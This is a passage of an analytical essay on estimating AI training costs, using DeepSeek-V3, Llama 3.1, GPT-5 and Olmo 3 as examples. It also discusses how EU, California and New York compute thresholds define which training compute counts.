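These sums are only illustrative, because each share is calculated from a company's spending over a year, not from its spending on one model. Suppose a company spends $100 million on R&D compute in a year, including $5 million on the final run for model A and $15 million on the final run for model B. Its final-run share is 20%, so the formula assigns $25 million to A and $75 million to B. But if $60 million went to experiments on a new design for A, which B reused, and the remaining $20 million went to B, the real costs were $65 million and $35 million. The formula also includes in V3's cost research on models that DeepSeek had not yet released, or never would.

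The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's could be between 13% and 39%, and that uncertainty alone turns the $25 million figure into a range of $14 million to $43 million.

The formula can be tested on open projects that recorded their total compute. Ai2's final runs for Olmo 3 would cost $2.97 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Dividing by the three companies' shares gives a total of $13 million to $31 million. The recorded total was $16.7 million, so the formula works reasonably well for Olmo 3. It overestimates for SmolLM3, whose main run took 276,480 GPU-hours. The formula gives a total of 1.2 million to 2.9 million GPU-hours, about three to seven times the 437,760 that Hugging Face recorded, though the recorded figure excludes post-training.

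Evidence about single models or model families mostly gives lower figures for V3:

| Basis | Other computing as a multiple of the final run | V3's development cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that DeepSeek published | 0.3 | $7 million |
| Ai2's 2025 study of OLMo models | 0.5 | $8 million |
| Cottier and colleagues' median | 1.2 | $12 million |
| Lambert's guess for V3 | 2 to 4 | $16 million to $27 million |
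| Olmo 3, pre-training and mid-training | 3.9 | $27 million |

The $7 million is a minimum, since DeepSeek published few of its failures. For V3 alone, $8 million to $27 million is a more believable range than $25 million to $58 million. The $58 million figure is possible, but it corresponds to 29 million H800-hours, nearly all that V3's cluster running nonstop and High-Flyer's A100s at half occupancy could together supply in a year. That would have left DeepSeek little computing for other models or for its users, unless it had many more chips, as SemiAnalysis believed.

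All these figures value chip time at $2 an hour, whatever DeepSeek actually paid for it.

### Adding the earlier models

Another way to correct the figure is to add the final training runs of the models that led to V3. The main candidates are DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek 67B, the largest model in the company's first general language-model paper.

The argument for counting V2 is strong because V3 inherited V2's attention and mixture-of-experts designs, and keeps V2's settings for minor details that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* doesn't specify. A team without V2 would have needed some other large run to gain the same confidence in those designs. The argument is weaker for the 67-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token and so could not have tested V3's central design, although the team surely learned from building it.

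On the other hand, DeepSeek released both earlier models as products and would presumably have trained them even if V3 had never followed. V3 also didn't start from their weights, so none of their training went directly into it. And if every model's cost includes those of its predecessors, adding up the costs counts the same runs more than once. Suppose the two earlier runs cost $1 million and $3 million (invented figures). The three models would then cost $1 million, $4 million and $9.6 million, or $14.6 million in total, although their final runs together cost only $9.6 million.

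They belong in an estimate of what a newcomer would have to spend to get from nothing to V3 without anyone's published results, but not in an estimate of how much the decision to make V3 added to DeepSeek's spending. Either way, the sum would leave out small experiments and failed runs, so it would not estimate the same quantity as the range above.

### Comparing one final run with another

The headline figure needs no correction when it is used to compare the efficiency of final training runs. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for V3, about one eleventh of the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B, an open model released five months earlier. The comparison is fair because both companies counted final training and left out experiments, and the two chips do arithmetic at the same speed.

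The gap comes mostly from V3's design. Llama 3.1 405B uses all 405 billion parameters for each token and V3 uses 37 billion, a ratio of 10.9. If Meta trained on a similar amount of text, that ratio accounts for nearly the whole gap, and differences in how fast the chips worked mattered little. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 still scored higher than every other open model on MMLU and GPQA.

The comparison goes wrong when someone corrects only one side. Llama's run would cost $62 million at $2 an hour. Set against the $58 million estimate for V3, it makes the elevenfold gap disappear, but only because $58 million includes experiments and $62 million doesn't. If development took a multiple m of the final run at each company, then

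ratio of development costs = 11 × m for Meta ÷ m for DeepSeek

If DeepSeek and Meta had equal multiples, the gap between them is still elevenfold. It shrinks to 1.6-fold if DeepSeek's multiple was 10.4 (based on OpenAI's share) and Meta's only 1.5, and grows to 77-fold if those multiples are swapped. Nobody has published either company's multiple, so the efficiency of their research is not well established, unlike that of the runs.

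A fair comparison can still mislead if the other model is a poor yardstick. Companies that kept their costs secret may have trained their models more efficiently than Meta did.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Dario Amodei made this argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay he published in late January 2025. He had two reasons to describe V3 as unremarkable. He is the chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and he was campaigning for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The case for those controls would have been weaker if a Chinese company had found a way to do without large numbers of chips.

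Better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the cost of training a model of a given ability, and he guessed that this cost was falling about fourfold a year. A 2020 paper by his team had estimated the yearly reduction from algorithms alone at 1.68-fold. At his rate, a model in early 2025 should match the leading American models of a year earlier at a third or a quarter of the cost. V3 was weaker than those models, and he thought the gap was equivalent to a factor of about two in training cost. Multiplying four by two gives eight, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as its American rivals would be on trend.

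He wrote that V3's rival Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's main model of 2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

The conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet's exact training cost, which Amodei withheld. V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost eight times $5.576 million, or $45 million. A lower cost would put V3 behind the trend, and a higher one would put it ahead. But Amodei also wrote that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and a fourfold yearly fall in cost amounts to only 2.2-fold in 7 months and 3.2-fold in 10. With those gaps, V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost between $25 million and $35 million. His rough figure for Sonnet, "a few $10M's", could be above or below that range.

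The factor of two is also Amodei's own judgement. DeepSeek partly supports it, reporting that V3 did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering tasks, but also claimed comparable performance overall. Amodei's claim that the cost ratio was far smaller than the headlines implied is much better supported than his claim that V3 was no better than the trend. Even at $50 million, Sonnet would have cost nine times as much as V3, whereas news stories had compared V3's millions with billions.

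Amodei accepted the $6 million figure and separated it from DeepSeek's research spending, much as DeepSeek had done. He was less careful with the company's total spending, which he inferred was "not vastly different" from that of American laboratories because SemiAnalysis had counted 50,000 Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion by his estimate. But $1 billion is a purchase price. At Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation, chips worth that much would lose about $320 million of value in a year, while OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Even doubling the $320 million to approximate cloud rents leaves OpenAI's spending about eight times as high.

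Few of the replies dealt with the cost trend directly. One commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post about the essay, asked whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, the model that learned to reason without example answers. That is a reasonable complaint about his verdict on R1, but R1-Zero has no bearing on whether V3 was cheap for its date. Another commenter wondered how models that cost tens of millions of dollars could justify the revenue investors expected of Nvidia. Part of the answer is that developers also need computing for experiments and for serving users, and the cost of a final run includes neither.

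Brookings' commentary *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) took the opposing view, arguing that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing engineers to use limited computing more efficiently. Amodei's trend, if right, would weaken that argument, because a model with ordinary efficiency for its date needs no special explanation. The trend wouldn't refute the argument, since DeepSeek might have fallen behind it without that pressure.

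### Forecasts that rest on the final run

Many forecasts of AI progress use the compute in final training runs to represent a developer's effort, because outsiders can estimate it for each model. This method works only while final runs make up about the same share of the developer's research compute.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows how the final run's share of R&D compute can change. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5's final run probably took less compute than that of GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Before GPT-5, each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the last. Yet OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was projected to rise by about 80%, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so looking only at final runs would wrongly suggest that OpenAI was cutting back.

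If OpenAI's spending on final runs had halved, from $480 million to $240 million, final runs' share of R&D compute would have fallen from 9.6% to 2.7%. A forecaster who assumed that the share was still 9.6% would have estimated the 2025 total at $2.5 billion, little more than a quarter of the projection.

GPT-5's final run was smaller because OpenAI had found post-training to be a better use of computing power. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much computing power on pre-training as on post-training. Then new reinforcement-learning methods made extra post-training far more productive. Epoch AI illustrates this with a model that took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could give the same performance. These figures are rough, and the saving varies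 between tests.

The new methods took many experiments to get working, and experiments require more computing on a larger model. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time or the computing to run them on a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it used a smaller one. If so, a shortage of computing for research kept the final training run small. A forecaster who expects run size to grow in line with a company's chips would miss this.

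The $5 billion and $9 billion come from projections reported by The Information. If OpenAI spread its research computing costs over four years instead of two, the 2024 figure would be $7 billion, and the increase would be much smaller. Both totals include work on every OpenAI model, so they don't prove that GPT-5 took more computing to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it probably did, which seems right but is still an inference.

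Forecasters also use final runs to measure algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for a given performance. The result depends on whether they measure the cost of being first or the cost of repeating what someone else has done. Suppose a leading developer spends $50 million on experiments and $10 million on a final run. A year later, after another $40 million of experiments, it can reach the same performance with a $2.5 million run. For a follower who knows the developer's methods, the cost has fallen fourfold, from $10 million to $2.5 million. For the developer, which also paid for the experiments, the cost has fallen only 1.4-fold, from $60 million to $42.5 million.

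Estimates based on final runs measure how much the cost of repeating an existing result has fallen. They help predict how soon many developers could train a model comparable to last year's best, provided that the methods become public. They are less useful for predicting how fast the leading developers would advance if their supply of chips stopped growing, because the experiments behind the fourfold saving also need chips. A forecast that assumes algorithmic progress requires no chips will be too optimistic about developers with few chips for research.

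Comparing just two runs can give absurd rates of algorithmic progress. Most of the elevenfold gap between Llama 3.1 405B and V3 came from a mixture-of-experts design that was already available to Meta when it trained Llama. Attributing the whole gap to five months of algorithmic progress would imply a yearly rate of about 300-fold.

### What legal thresholds count

Governments use training compute to identify models that need extra safety measures, so lawmakers have had to decide which computing counts. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole EU market, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26.

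The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025). Developers should count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions. This includes the computing used to generate training data, unless the data is publicly accessible, and it covers samples the developer discarded. A developer that generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100. When a developer starts from existing weights or merges several models, the computing used to train those weights also counts.

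The Commission doesn't count computing that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", and gives exploratory research and failed experiments in data generation as examples. The guidelines don't mention abandoned pre-training runs, but by the same reasoning a run whose weights the developer discarded would be exempt. Developers can also leave out safety tests, the training of reward models, and the training of a larger model whose answers they use for distillation.

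California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a much shorter definition. The computing total "shall include" the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to the database copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The definition doesn't mention experiments, discarded runs or generated data. The words "shall include" leave some room to argue that other computing counts too, but the threshold applies to the computing used to train the model, which most readers would take to exclude earlier experiments.

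New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the headline-figure convention. It applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and had a compute cost above $100 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined compute cost as the cost of the "final training run" at average American cloud prices. A developer with paid-off chips would therefore have had to price its final run as if it rented them, but its experiments on those chips would not have counted toward the $100 million.

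That version had a separate rule for distilled models, which applied if the model's compute cost at least $5 million and the larger model it was distilled from was above the main threshold. V3's compute would have cost more than $5 million at DeepSeek's assumed $2 an hour, but less at $1.79. Even at $2, the rule would have applied only if DeepSeek had distilled V3 from such a model, which it denies doing deliberately.

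The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, drops the cost test and copies California's wording on compute. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its strictest duties now apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

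| Computing | EU guidelines | California, and New York as amended | New York's original version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Included | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included | Included if part of the final run |
| Experiments | Exempt | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Discarded runs | Probably exempt | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Generated data | Included unless public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
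| Training a larger model for distillation | Exempt | Not mentioned | Left out, but a lower cost threshold for the distilled model |

These choices could determine whether a model like V3 falls under the EU's presumption. Its pre-training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the 10^25 threshold. If experiments counted, and V3's took twice as much compute as its pre-training, the total would be just under the threshold. If they took four times as much, the top of Lambert's range, the total would be about 1.7 × 10^25, above the threshold.

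DeepSeek-V4-Pro is closer to the threshold, even without counting experiments. By the six-FLOP rule, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold. That rule leaves out some operations in the attention layers, and including them raised V3's total by about 12%. A similar increase would put V4-Pro over the threshold, though its attention design is different. Post-training on another trillion tokens or generating about 3 trillion tokens of private training data would also put it over. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so DeepSeek could arrive in good faith at a figure on either side of the threshold.

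Leaving experiments out has practical advantages. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, sometimes before training begins. It can plan the size of a final run in advance, but it would struggle to divide years of shared research among its models. Under the EU rules, DeepSeek would not need to work out how to divide computing between V3 and R1, each of which helped to train the other. V3's total would include the computing that an R1 model used to write private training examples for V3, but not the computing used to train that R1 model.

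The exemption for distillation also leaves a gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keeps it in-house, and uses it to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data. If the large model uses 200 billion parameters per token, generating the data takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A smaller model trained on that data with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would have a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Counting the large model's training as well would bring the total to nearly six times the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, however little compute its developer counted.
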